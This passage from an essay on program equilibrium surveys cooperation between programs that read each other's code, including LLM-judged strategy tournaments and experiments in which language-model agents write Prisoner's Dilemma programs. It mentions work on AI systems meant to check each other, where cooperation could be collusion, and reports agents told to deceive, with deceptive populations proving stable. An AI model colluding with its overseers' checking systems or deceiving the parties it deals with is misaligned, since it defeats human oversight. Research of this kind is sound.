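The same work examines programs that get only partial information about each other. A player might be able to switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player's program. If both players can always switch to any action this way, the equilibria in definite programs lead only to outcomes that are equilibria of the original game. In the token trade, both players then keep. The causal influence that supports giving depends entirely on what the other program can detect. The chance of detection in the token trade must be above ½ to deter a secret switch to a program that keeps, as with translucent players, whose plans may leak.

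In the experiments, each program received probabilities for which program it was facing, and cooperated if it was confident enough of facing one with which it would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. With a required confidence of 80% and one type of information, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 it was an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough. (Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check each other, where cooperation between the systems could be harmful collusion.)

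### Language models as readers and authors

Reading an unfamiliar program is hard. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three entries in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Glass replaces the programs with short documents in ordinary English and uses a language model to determine what each document implies when its author faces another author.

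In each round, one player either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Every pair of strategies plays two rounds, swapping roles, and a player values *v* units at ln(1 + *v*). The two rounds together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's total value is 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, the taker gets 7.55 and the sharer 3.43.

Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, won the nine-strategy tournament with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4. Claude Opus 4.6 was the original judge, and two other models agreed with 97.5% and 96.3% of its 81 decisions.

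The cooperation also depended on the judge. When Mirror meets Mirror, the documents are consistent with both players sharing and with both taking, and nothing like Löb's theorem determines which happens. The judge model chose sharing, but one that interpreted the same documents less generously could have produced mutual taking.

If everyone submits "always take", nobody gains by switching alone, so this is still an equilibrium. But another strategy in the tournament weakly dominates "always take", so Glass concludes that an author who assigns some probability to every document in the set should not submit it. This gives a causal decision maker a reason to avoid the bad equilibrium, though only for a given set of documents, because someone could always write a new one that rewards taking.

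Language models can also write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* by testing whether models could read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when revealing class names were removed and 84% when almost all names were scrambled.

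They then had Kimi K2 agents write Python programs for two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid. Each match had ten stages. At every stage after the first, the agents could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could inspect each other's code as they ran. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They repeated each match ten times.

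The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies like tit for tat. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, the pure payoff maximizers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

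These results are weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation, because ten rounds of play also let programs reward and punish each other for earlier moves. A one-shot game would distinguish between the two explanations.

### The author and the program

Program equilibrium requires the players to choose well when they submit programs, but it doesn't require the programs themselves to choose well. A copy program compares two files, and Oesterheld's program copies the move that its simulation produces. If red's program instead read green's, worked out what green's would do and chose the best reply, it would always keep, because keeping is dominant. FairBot would find no proof that such a program gives, so it would keep as well. A causal decision maker therefore has reason to submit a program that doesn't follow the plain causal procedure.

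Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code. Red benefits because green's program analyses red's, possibly before red's program returns an answer. Glass similarly thinks that open strategies reward functional decision theory. Both are right that a program deciding causally at the last moment would do badly. But a programmer who chooses the program beforehand can reach mutual giving by ordinary causal reasoning, just as a player could before being copied.

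Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that the theory leaves open how the program itself should reason. They would like a learning system to discover for itself that it can use something like Oesterheld's program. Recursive joint simulation comes closer to an answer, because the simulated agents are the players themselves and nobody has to bind them to a rule in advance. Each player can use causal reasoning and still choose to give, because it is probably in a simulation, where its choice will affect what the players above it do.
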